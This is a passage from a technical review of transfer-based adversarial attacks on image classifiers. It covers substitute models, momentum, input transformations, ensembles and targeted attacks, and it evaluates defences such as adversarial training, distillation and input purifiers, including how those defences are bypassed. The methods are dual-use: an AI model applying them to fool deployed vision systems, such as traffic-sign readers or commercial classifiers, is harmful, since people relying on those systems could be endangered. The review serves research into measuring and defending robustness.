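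A public model may also be a poor substitute because publishers usually release the most accurate version of a network. That version may have been trained past the point where its adversarial examples transfer best, or with methods such as label smoothing that can reduce transfer. An attacker can retrain it, but that requires suitable data and some of the work that using a public model was meant to avoid.

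Labels from the target would let the attacker correct these mismatches. For example, the attacker could take a public network and continue training it on images that the target has labelled. Juuti and colleagues note that attacks that copied models for harder tasks, such as CIFAR-10, assumed that both the target and the copy started from networks trained on ImageNet. This shared starting point makes copying easier, so those results may not hold for a target trained from scratch.

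Without any labels from the target, the attacker cannot tell which of several public models is the best source, or whether $\varepsilon$ is large enough. Finding out takes far fewer queries than training a substitute. Testing 100 altered pictures from each of four models takes 400 queries, and the standard error of each measured transfer rate is at most five percentage points. That is enough to distinguish a source that works half the time from one that works three quarters of the time.

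## One step, many steps and fitting the substitute too closely

Many small steps find more of a substitute's weaknesses than one large step does, but the target may not share them.

The same problem in training is called overfitting. A model trained for too long on too few pictures learns accidental details of those pictures and does worse on new ones. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, point out that crafting an adversarial example resembles training a model. The attacker adjusts pixels instead of weights, and transfer to the target corresponds to accuracy on new pictures. The substitute serves as the training data, so using only one substitute is like training a model on a single picture.

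### What the extra steps add

A short calculation shows where the overfitting could come from. Let $g$ be the substitute's input gradient at the original image and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the image changes. For simplicity, suppose the attacker follows the gradient itself rather than its sign. A first step of $\alpha g$ takes the image to a point where the gradient is about $g + \alpha H g$. After a second step, the perturbation is

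$$\delta = 2\alpha g + \alpha^2 H g.$$

A single step with the same total step size gives only $2\alpha g$. The extra term depends on the curvature of the substitute's loss. If the target's loss has similar curvature, the term also helps the attack on the target. Otherwise it wastes part of the perturbation or pushes the image in the wrong direction.

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) proves that, at equal total step size, many steps produce larger interactions between pixels than one step does. This means that more of the perturbation's effect comes from changing pixels together rather than separately. The paper relies on earlier experiments, not this proof, for the claim that such perturbations transfer less well.

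### Two ways of counting

Those experiments disagree, partly because researchers count successes in two ways. Some papers report the absolute transfer rate, which is the share of all crafted examples that fool the target, and others report how much of the attack's success on the substitute carries over. Suppose a single step fools the substitute on 600 of 1,000 images and the target on 400, while an iterated attack fools the substitute on all 1,000 and the target on 500. For the single step, 67% of the success carries over, compared with 50% for the iterated attack, but the iterated attack causes more errors on the target.

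In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained four closely related networks on ImageNet and attacked each with examples made on the others at $\varepsilon = 16/255$. Of the single-step examples that fooled their source network, an average of 54% also fooled another network, compared with 39% for the iterated attack. The absolute error rates were much closer, at 51% and 46% (averages calculated from the reported rates).

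The single-step attack fooled its source network less often, so the images it succeeded on may have been the easier ones, which other networks also get wrong. The higher share of its examples that transferred therefore doesn't necessarily mean that single-step perturbations are better. The share still matters to an attacker who tests every example on the substitute and submits only those that work. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterated attacks overfit to the source network's parameters, but did not investigate further.

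Dong and colleagues found that iterative attacks transferred slightly worse in absolute terms too. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all their networks classified correctly, so ordinary errors did not inflate the results. Across the twelve source-target pairings of four networks, one-step attacks at $\varepsilon = 16/255$ fooled the target 28.6% of the time on average, and ten-step attacks 24.2%. When they increased the number of steps from one to ten with one of these networks as the source, transfer gradually fell.

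The replication by Juuti and colleagues found the opposite on MNIST, where iteration more than doubled untargeted transfer. Their substitutes were trained on the target's labels and may have shared more of its curvature. Their $\varepsilon$ was also about four times as large, and the gradient at the original image predicts the loss less accurately over a longer distance. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered.

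In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the labels of a random forest that detected malware from 30 numerical features. They then compared one-step and ten-step attacks.

| Experiment | Substitute, one step | Substitute, many steps | Target, one step | Target, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, one Inception v3 to another | 65% | 78% | 52% | 51% |
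| Dong and colleagues, average of all pairs | 65.4% | 99.5% | 28.6% | 24.2% |
| Alevcan and colleagues, ε = 0.15 standard deviations | about 66% | about 66% | 52.9% | 43.7% |

The single-step attack beat the iterated attack on the forest at every $\varepsilon$ tested. Alevcan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but their figures don't support this. They report the ratio of the target's error rate to the substitute's. Dividing the target's error rate by this ratio gives a substitute error rate of about 66% for both attacks at every $\varepsilon$. If that is right, the iterated attack fitted the substitute no more closely than the single-step attack did.

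The iterated perturbations were also about 21% shorter, which made them less likely to cross the thresholds in the forest's trees. Size seems to explain only part of the gap. The iterated perturbation at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ was about as long as the single-step one at 0.15, but it fooled the forest 45.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the single-step one. At smaller sizes, the gap in a similar comparison is less than three percentage points. The study covered only one pair of models and altered lists of features rather than working programs.

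### Momentum

Dong and colleagues tried to keep the strength of the iterated attack without its poor transfer. Their method adds each new gradient to a running total and follows the sign of the total:

$$m^{(k+1)} = \mu\, m^{(k)} + \frac{\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\!\left(m^{(k+1)}\right).$$

The total $m$ starts at zero, and $\mu$ sets how much of it is kept at each step. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its derivatives' absolute values prevents one steep gradient from dominating the total. With $T$ steps of size $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$, no pixel can change by more than $\varepsilon$. Transfer was best at about $\mu = 1$, where the total gives every past gradient equal weight.

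Momentum is meant to remove the parts of the gradient that keep changing from step to step. Suppose one pixel's scaled derivatives over four steps are 3, −1, 2 and −1. The ordinary iterated attack alternately brightens and darkens the pixel, leaving it where it started. With $\mu = 1$, the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so the attack brightens the pixel at every step and takes it to the perturbation limit.

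In the ImageNet experiment, momentum raised average transfer from 24.2% to 52.4%, and the attack still fooled its source model 99.5% of the time. Dong and colleagues think that steadier steps carry the image past small regions where only the substitute is wrong. They also mention that momentum may help simply because steadier steps make the perturbation longer, as the example illustrates, and longer perturbations tend to transfer better. On MNIST, Juuti and colleagues found that momentum helped targeted attacks but reduced untargeted transfer.

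### Random resizing

Another remedy changes the picture before computing each gradient. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) uses the update

$$x^{(k+1)} = \operatorname{Clip}_\varepsilon\!\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, T(x^{(k)}), y)\right)\right).$$

With probability $p$, the transformation $T$ resizes the picture to a random size and places it at a random position in a frame of zeros. Otherwise it leaves the picture unchanged. The attacker applies the resulting change to the original picture.

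Part of an ordinary gradient depends on how the picture lines up with the substitute's filters. That part changes when the picture shifts or shrinks, so it tends to cancel out over many steps, while changes that work at many sizes and positions accumulate. The method is the ordinary iterated attack when $p = 0$. With $p = 1$, the substitute never receives the unaltered picture, and the examples tend to fool other models much more often but the substitute less often. In the experiments, resizing and padding the pictures gave better transfer than rotating or flipping them.

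Resizing may reduce transfer from an adversarially trained substitute. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that these transformations can hurt transfer from robust models, and that resizing causes most of the harm. An attacker therefore can't assume that resizing will add to the advantage of a slightly robust substitute.

### Several substitutes at once

The usual remedy for overfitting is more training data, which here means more substitutes. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) introduced this approach. A perturbation that has to fool several networks at once can't depend on the peculiarities of one. Averaging across the networks is meant to cancel the parts of their gradients that differ.

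The attacker can average the networks' probabilities, as Liu and colleagues did, or their losses or raw scores. With weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, averaging the raw scores gives

$$\bar Z(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, Z^{(k)}(x),$$

and the attacker computes a single loss from $\bar Z$.

Dong and colleagues compared all three methods by attacking three networks together and testing the resulting examples on a fourth. Averaging raw scores worked best. With momentum, it fooled the fourth network 78.8% of the time on average, compared with 75.4% for averaging probabilities and 72.6% for averaging losses.

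The average loss can be high even when the attack fails on one of the networks. Suppose the losses on three networks are 8, 8 and 0.1. The average is 5.4, although the third network still gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. Averaging the probabilities instead gives the correct label about 0.3, nearly all of it from the third network, so the attack focuses on lowering that network's probability.

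The same experiment is good evidence for the comparison with training. The table shows average transfer among the same four networks, calculated from the reported rates.

| Attack | One substitute | Three substitutes, raw scores averaged |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Ten steps | 24.2% | 57.8% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 52.4% | 78.8% |

Ten steps did worse than one step when the attack used one substitute, but much better when it used three substitutes. The overfitting explanation predicts this, because adding substitutes is like enlarging a training set, which allows a longer search before the search starts to fit accidental details.

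An attacker who labels pictures by querying the target can train several substitutes on the same labeled set, so adding substitutes need not require more queries. However, substitutes trained on the same few pictures may share some errors, which averaging across them cannot remove.

### Current rates for convolutional networks and transformers

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested many of them under the same conditions. Most tests used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the substitute. The untargeted attacks used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, $\varepsilon = 16/255$ and, for iterated methods, ten steps by default. The table gives averages of the reported rates for three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers.

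| Attack | ResNet-50 (substitute) | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| Iterated | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| Iterated with momentum | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7% | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% |

MEF searches for an image whose close neighbours also have a high loss. OPS combines various image transformations with random perturbations. Many recent methods, including these two, compute gradients at several altered versions of the image in each step, so they need much more computation than the early attacks. The comparison doesn't correct for this.

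The ordinary iterated attack again transferred less well than a single step. The single step fooled VGG-16 54.6% of the time and the substitute it was computed on 49.2% of the time. A transfer rate measured relative to success on the substitute can therefore exceed 100%, which is another reason to report absolute rates.

These rates include mistakes the targets would make without an attack, which matter most for the weakest attacks. The iterated attack produced an error rate of only 7.5% on ViT, the simplest of the transformers, and ViT would probably have made some of those errors without the perturbation.

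Transformers were harder to fool with every method in the table, but better methods greatly narrowed the gap. Attacking four convolutional networks at once also helped. With momentum, this raised the error rate on the transformers to 54.4%, more than twice the rate with ResNet-50 alone.

The gap may exist partly because transformers are harder to fool, and not only because the architectures differ. When the substitute was ViT, an attack designed for transformers fooled the four convolutional networks 68.9% of the time on average and the other three transformers 68.5%. If mismatched designs were the main obstacle, the convolutional networks should have been harder to fool. However, this comparison leaves out ViT itself, which was usually the hardest of the four transformers to fool.

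Smoother perturbations seem to transfer more easily between convolutional networks and transformers. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstructs it. Altering these numbers instead of the pixels produced broad, smooth changes rather than fine noise. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, the method fooled four convolutional targets about 91% of the time, almost the same as BFA, an established attack. Against four transformers, it succeeded 86.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% for BFA.

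However, the smooth attack may have used larger perturbations, because Shaar and colleagues penalized changes beyond 16/255 but did not forbid them. By their formula, exceeding the limit by 0.05 (about 13 brightness steps) on every pixel adds a penalty of only 0.5, which a modest increase in the substitute's loss would outweigh. Some of the attack's advantage could therefore come from changes that other methods were not allowed to make.

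### Why a chosen label is harder

Liu and colleagues found that untargeted examples transferred easily, but targeted ones made with existing methods "almost never transfer with their target labels". The target model might misclassify the picture, but not as the label the attacker wanted.

The two attacks place very different demands on the target's raw scores. An untargeted attack succeeds if

$$Z_j(x') > Z_y(x') \quad \text{for at least one wrong label } j,$$

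while a targeted attack needs

$$Z_t(x') > Z_j(x') \quad \text{for every other label } j.$$

In a targeted attack with 1,000 labels, the chosen label must score higher than the other 999. Any difference between the models can make the attack fail by raising the score of some third label. In an untargeted attack, the same change could make the attack succeed, because any wrong label counts.

Kurakin and colleagues tested an iterated attack that pushed each picture towards the label to which the source network gave the lowest probability. The attack fooled the source network almost every time but transferred poorly to another network of the same design. That network misclassified only 32% of the altered pictures, counting any wrong label as an error, and networks of this kind normally misclassify about 22% of unaltered photographs.

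Liu and colleagues addressed the problem by attacking several networks together. In the form given by the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), with $F_t^{(k)}$ written here for the probability that network $k$ assigns to the chosen label, the attacker minimizes

$$-\log\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, F_t^{(k)}(x')\right) + \lambda \|x' - x\|.$$

The first term rewards agreement on label $t$, and the second keeps the perturbation small. For the first time, a large share of the targeted examples transferred with the chosen label. Liu and colleagues also used examples made on several networks to fool Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier whose internals they could not see.

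The 2026 benchmark shows that targeted attacks have improved considerably but remain uneven. It used the same conditions as before, except that iterated attacks ran for 300 steps instead of ten. Random guessing would produce the chosen label 0.1% of the time.

| Targeted attack | ResNet-50 (substitute) | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 100.0% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
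| OPS | 84.4% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 60.5% | 49.1% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 82.8% | 73.7% |

SU, which optimizes the perturbation on the whole image and a random crop, fooled the substitute every time but rarely fooled other models. OPS was the best untargeted method in the earlier table, but it produced the chosen label less than a quarter of the time. An attacker therefore can't rely on untargeted results to choose a targeted method.

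L2T did better than Everywhere on every undefended target in a table by Wang, Ge and colleagues, although they describe Everywhere as the best of the methods that transform the input. Everywhere attacks many regions of the image at once, while L2T learns which combination of transformations to apply at each step. L2T was developed for untargeted attacks.

L2T's targeted version also produced the chosen label on Visformer, one of the transformers, 93.6% of the time, while its untargeted version caused an error only 88.0% of the time. Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, so the gap must come from different settings, probably the targeted version's 290 extra steps. If so, a long search need not overfit the substitute when the transformations keep changing the substitute's input.

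Attacking several networks doesn't guarantee targeted transfer either. In the benchmark, the basic version of the multi-network attack produced the chosen label less than 1% of the time on each of the four transformers. Liu and colleagues reported their success in 2016, before vision transformers existed.

### Other training data and other kinds of model

In most of these experiments, as in the earlier tests with public models, the substitute and target were trained on the same images and labels. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, argue that this overstates how well attacks transfer. They list many well-known attacks tested this way, including the momentum and resizing methods.

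To avoid the overlap, they collected about two million pictures from the internet and trained substitutes on selected classes. When each substitute only had to distinguish one kind of object from everything else, the attacks lowered the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers by between 10.66% and 20.51% on average. That is far less damage than in the benchmark, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared data, because these substitutes had also learned a much simpler task and a generator network produced the perturbations. The benchmark rates of over 90% were therefore measured under favourable conditions, and these two studies don't show how far they would fall against a classifier trained on private data.

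Transfer attacks can also target multimodal models, which take pictures and text and can describe a picture or answer questions about it. Many of these models use an image encoder trained so that a picture and its caption get similar lists of numbers. An attacker can alter a picture until an openly available encoder gives it numbers far from those of its true caption, in the hope that another model will describe it wrongly. In their review, Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute transfer between such models to the similar way in which they represent pictures and text, and cite an attack that changes both the picture and the text to fool unseen models. They add that attacks often transfer poorly when they ignore how the model combines the two. The review gives no success rates for these attacks, and its benchmark covers only image classifiers, so its high success rates don't show how often a commercial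 multimodal model would misdescribe an altered picture.

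## Defences and what transfer reveals about them

A classifier is robust on an image at $\varepsilon$ if no perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon$ makes it return a wrong label. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they usually run an attack and report how often it fails. A defence can make that attack fail more often without making the model more robust.

### Gradient masking

Papernot and colleagues use the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Let $\delta_{\text{att}}$ be the perturbation that a gradient-based attack finds. A robust model has a low loss even at the worst permitted perturbation. A masked model has a low loss at the one the attack found, but a much higher loss elsewhere:

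$$J(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{att}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The harmful perturbations still exist, but the model's own gradient doesn't lead to them. The gradient of an undefended substitute may.

Suppose the target in the four-pixel example rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. The score is then constant except where a pixel jumps from one rounded value to the next, so its derivatives are zero and a direct attack can't use them to choose a perturbation. But the substitute's perturbation at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ turns the image into $(0.4,\ 0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.3)$. Rounding doesn't change those values, so the target's score still falls to $-0.09$.

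Gradient masking can be accidental, as *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) points out. It can also be partial, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes ways to measure how much masking a network has.

### Adversarial training in 2016

Papernot and colleagues first tested adversarial training on Google's service. Because they could not create new adversarial examples at every training step there, they added large batches of them at a few points. The resulting model misclassified 8.75% of unaltered digits and 100% of the adversarial examples made with a substitute trained with six rounds of augmentation.

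To test the defence properly, the researchers trained an MNIST target on their own machine and added fresh adversarial examples, made with the fast gradient sign method, after every batch. The last two columns of the table give the target's error rate.

| Training ε | Attack ε | Examples computed on the target | Examples computed on the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
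| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

When the defence trained at $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the transferred attack at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ caused almost four times as many errors as the direct attack. The defence may have given hardly any protection against transfer. The best substitute for the undefended local target reached a transfer rate of 75.74% at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and, by interpolation, about 40% at 0.3. These rates are close to those in the table, though the defended and undefended targets may have differed in other ways.

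Adversarial training with perturbations of 0.3 stopped both the direct and the transferred attack at that size. When the attacks used perturbations of 0.4, the direct attack did better than the transferred one, as is usual. Papernot and colleagues concluded that resistance to small perturbations is a form of gradient masking, while resistance to larger ones does block the substitute attack.

Later results cast doubt on the second conclusion. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) trained MNIST networks of five designs on single-step examples with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Four of the five made more errors on the best single-step attack transferred from an undefended network than on the fast gradient sign method applied directly. One network misclassified 3.7% of the direct examples and 29.3% of the transferred ones. The undefended networks were trained on the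 same data as the target, so they were probably better substitutes than the one from 2016. The 1.31% in the table may therefore reflect a weak substitute rather than a strong target.

A change of 0.3 per pixel is also unusually easy to resist on MNIST, where most pixels are fully black or fully white. Tramèr and colleagues added a step that turns every pixel black or white before the image reaches an ordinary network, and an iterated attack then caused at most 11.4% errors. When they first rotated the digits by 20 degrees, the network read more than 95% of them correctly without an attack, but only 65% under attack.

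### When a transferred attack beats a direct one

An attacker who knows the target's weights can always ignore them and train a substitute, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack. If examples transferred from a substitute fool the target more often than examples crafted directly on the target, the direct attack must have missed effective perturbations, and its low success rate makes the target look more robust than it is.

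Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, include this among five signs of masking. The others are:

- One step works better than many.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger $\varepsilon$ does not raise the success rate.
- The attack still fails on some images when there is no limit on the perturbation.

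According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a model that resists direct attacks well and transferred ones fairly well probably combines masking with some real robustness. The 2016 target trained at 0.15 fits this pattern, with about 90% accuracy under the direct attack at 0.3 and 61% under the transferred one. But the training may have added little real robustness, because the undefended target seems to have resisted transfer about as well.

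A model that shows none of the five signs may still have masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) responded with a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

### Distillation and other ways to hide a gradient

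Defensive distillation trains a network on the probabilities produced by an earlier network. During training, both networks divide their raw scores by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax. Afterwards, the owner sets $T$ back to 1.

This makes the finished network extremely confident. If the correct label led by 2 after division by $T = 100$, it leads by 200 without the division. The probability of the runner-up is then about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, and the gradient of the loss shrinks by a similar factor. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds numbers this small to zero. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each derivative, so it can work with very small derivatives, but derivatives rounded to zero give it no direction.

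Papernot and colleagues distilled MNIST targets at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. Distillation worked against the fast gradient sign method when they applied the attack directly to the target, but the substitute attack succeeded at every temperature. They suggest this is because distillation reduces the gradients around the training points, while the undistilled substitute keeps the gradients that the attack needs.

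The temperature $T$ also doesn't affect the labels an attacker gets by querying a distilled target, because dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change which one is largest. Carlini and Wagner later defeated distillation with a direct attack as well.

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which defences hide gradients, and a way round each:

- **Shattered gradients** come from operations such as rounding, which have no usable derivative. The attacker runs the operation normally but uses the derivative of a smooth approximation.
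- **Stochastic gradients** come from random changes to the picture or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long chains of computation. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the chain.

The remedy for shattered gradients is a small version of the substitute attack. Many defences pass the picture through a cleaning step $g$ that changes it little, so $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker can then treat the derivative of $g$ as 1 and use

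$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

This replaces only the part of the target that has no useful gradient.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from the 2018 machine-learning conference ICLR whose designers claimed they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training on iteratively generated examples did not rely on hidden gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$.

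### Training on examples from other models

Single-step adversarial training can mask gradients because the network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface near each image so that a single step finds a poor perturbation.

Tramèr and colleagues found the bent loss surface in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained on ImageNet. A one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterated attack could reach on an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained version. Whereas distillation shrinks the gradient, adversarial training left this network with a larger gradient than the ordinary one (0.17 against 0.10), but it pointed in a direction unhelpful to the attacker.

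A small random step was enough to escape the misleading region. With $\varepsilon = 16/256$, the usual single gradient step made the defended network misclassify 26.6% of the photographs. When the researchers used half of $\varepsilon$ for a random change before computing the gradient, the rate rose to 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for two ordinary gradient steps.

The proposed remedy, ensemble adversarial training, generates some of the adversarial examples on other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network being trained cannot weaken those examples by changing its own loss surface, so it has to learn to classify them correctly.

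The table gives error rates on ImageNet. The last column gives the worst error rate across 20 attacks, all computed on networks that were not used in training.

| Network and training | Unaltered photographs | Direct, one step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
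| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

On Inception ResNet v2, the worst transferred attack added only 6.8 points to the error rate on unaltered photographs. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was 0.6 to 2.2 points lower than with ordinary training. Training also took longer, at 280 passes through the data for Inception v3 instead of 187.

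The defence is much weaker against an attacker who has the weights. Iterated attacks and attacks with a random first step worked about as well against it as against the network with plain adversarial training. The 20 transferred attacks were also weak by later standards. The strongest were single-step attacks, because the iterated ones rarely transferred, and methods such as momentum have since removed that weakness. Tramèr and colleagues' theorem bounds the error only against future attacks that are not "much stronger", on average, than those used in training.

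A public competition in 2017 tested the defence against other people's attacks. The Inception ResNet v2 network won the first round with an average accuracy of 95.3%, on images chosen to be easy. The researchers then released its weights, and many finalists built on it. The overall winner also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, came from a team that randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the released network.

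### A label for suspicious pictures

A classifier could also reject an input instead of classifying it. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) added a NULL label for invalid inputs and trained the network to give it more probability as more of the picture's pixels changed.

To decide how much probability to give the NULL label, they ran an attack that changes one pixel at a time. If changing a certain share of the pixels fooled the network on half of the validation pictures, they gave training pictures with that share altered a NULL probability of 0.5. For a digit, the correct label then got 0.45 and the nine wrong labels shared the remaining 0.05.

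The attackers in the tests had 150 labelled digits or 250 labelled signs, and they altered pictures by up to 20% of the largest possible change. A NULL answer counted as a failed attack.

| Data | Accuracy without NULL | Accuracy with NULL | Transfer with NULL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.35% | 99.46% | 0% |
| German traffic signs | 97.77% | 97.37% | near zero for changes to a few pixels, under 10% for changes to all |

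Ordinary accuracy therefore barely fell. The network mostly read slightly altered pictures of signs correctly and rejected heavily altered ones, so the remaining errors came from moderate changes.

The extra label also made it harder to train a substitute, because the target labelled most of the attacker's synthetic queries NULL. *PRADA* also reports a way to detect such queries, though Papernot and colleagues had argued that they are hard to detect if split among several users.

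Hosseini and colleagues tested only attackers who could not see the network, and the transferred attacks they used were simple by current standards. An attacker with the weights could search for perturbations that avoid both the correct label and NULL. This report cites no direct test of that, but Athalye and colleagues defeated another method for detecting adversarial examples, leaving it with 5% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

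Rejecting a picture can also be harmful. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that a car should hand control to the driver when it rejects a sign. But an attacker who only wants to keep the car from reading a stop sign still succeeds unless the driver reacts in time.

### Old defences against new attacks

The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues included five defended ImageNet models. All the attacks used an undefended ResNet-50 as the substitute and $\varepsilon = 16/255$. HGD and NRP are trained networks that clean the picture before classification. DiffPure adds noise to the picture, then uses an image generator to remove the noise, ideally along with the perturbation. Randomized smoothing classifies noisy copies of the picture and combines the predictions.

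| Defence | Iterated | Momentum | MEF | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 5.9% | 17.9% | 86.7% | 98.1% |
| DiffPure | 8.7% | 13.3% | 44.3% | 88.9% |
| Randomized smoothing | 26.2% | 27.4% | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 40.6% | 47.6% | 60.9% |
| NRP | 42.3% | 58.5% | 81.6% | 92.5% |

The ranking of the defences depends on the attack. HGD had the lowest error rate under the iterated attack and the highest under OPS, while adversarial training moved from fourth to first.

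The adversarially trained model would probably have made most of its errors on unaltered photographs too, since its error rate hardly changed between the weaker attacks. If so, adversarial training greatly reduced its accuracy on unaltered photographs. If it misclassified 39% of them, even OPS caused errors on only about 36% of the photographs it would otherwise have classified correctly.

### Weaknesses shared by a family of defences

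An attacker may do better with a substitute that has its own defence. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested this on eight purifiers, which clean a picture before a classifier sees it. They limited the perturbation to 4/255 and computed it through a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion model called DDIM, averaging the gradient over five random runs per step. The table gives error rates for five of the eight.

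| Purifier in the target | No attack | Attack computed without a purifier | Attack through a mean filter | Attack through DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 100.0% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 10.6% | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 58.0% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

DiffPure seemed almost immune to an ordinary attack, but examples made through DDIM fooled it almost two thirds of the time. The reported average transfer rate of 80.4% includes the classifier with no purifier, and the average over the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%. A defender who picked one of the eight at random for each picture would still face that average rate, so switching between purifiers would not help.

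The attacker had a large advantage in the experiment because every purifier fed the same ResNet-50 classifier, whose weights the attacker had. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that this does not make transfer inevitable, since examples made through the mean filter rarely fooled the diffusion purifiers. But a company would probably keep both its purifier and its classifier private, and the study did not test transfer when both were different.

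Attacks transferred much less between adversarially trained classifiers. Across four classifiers of different designs, direct attacks succeeded 30.2% of the time on average and transferred ones 5.8%, so the study's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", fits the purifiers better than these classifiers. Robustly trained image encoders inside a model that answers questions about pictures behaved more like the purifiers. Examples made on the FARE encoder fooled the system with the SimCLIP encoder 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.8% for a direct attack. Here too, the rest of the system was the same.

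Wang, Zheng and colleagues also warn that common tests overstate transfer. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the substitute, OPS fooled three other undefended networks 71.9% of the time at 16/255. The rate was 14.3% at 4/255, and 11.7% at 16/255 when the attack had to produce a chosen label. They argue that large perturbations may simply damage the picture, causing errors even in models that share no weaknesses.

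Damage alone is unlikely to explain the 71.9%. A plain iterated attack with the same limit fooled the same three networks only 6.2% of the time, so the direction of the perturbation must matter a great deal. A smaller $\varepsilon$ also weakens perturbations that exploit a weakness the networks really share. The comparison does show that a transfer rate at 16/255 is a poor guide to the risk from less visible changes.

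### What a low transfer rate leaves open

Let $R(\varepsilon)$ be the share of images on which some permitted perturbation fools the target, and $T_s(\varepsilon)$ the transfer rate from substitute $s$. Every transferred success is one of those perturbations, so

$$R(\varepsilon) \ge \max_s T_s(\varepsilon).$$

A high transfer rate from any substitute proves that the target is not robust at that $\varepsilon$, as long as people can still recognise the images. A low rate gives only a lower bound on $R$. It may be low because the target is robust, because the substitute's gradients point in the wrong direction, or because the attack overfitted the substitute.

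Testing a defence with only one substitute can be misleading, as the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the study by Wang, Zheng and colleagues shows. With perturbations limited to 4/255, examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled it 0.4% of the time, examples from robust networks of other designs about 7%, and a direct attack 32.2%. Testing with only the ordinary network, which has the same design, would have underestimated the direct attack's success rate by a factor of about 80.

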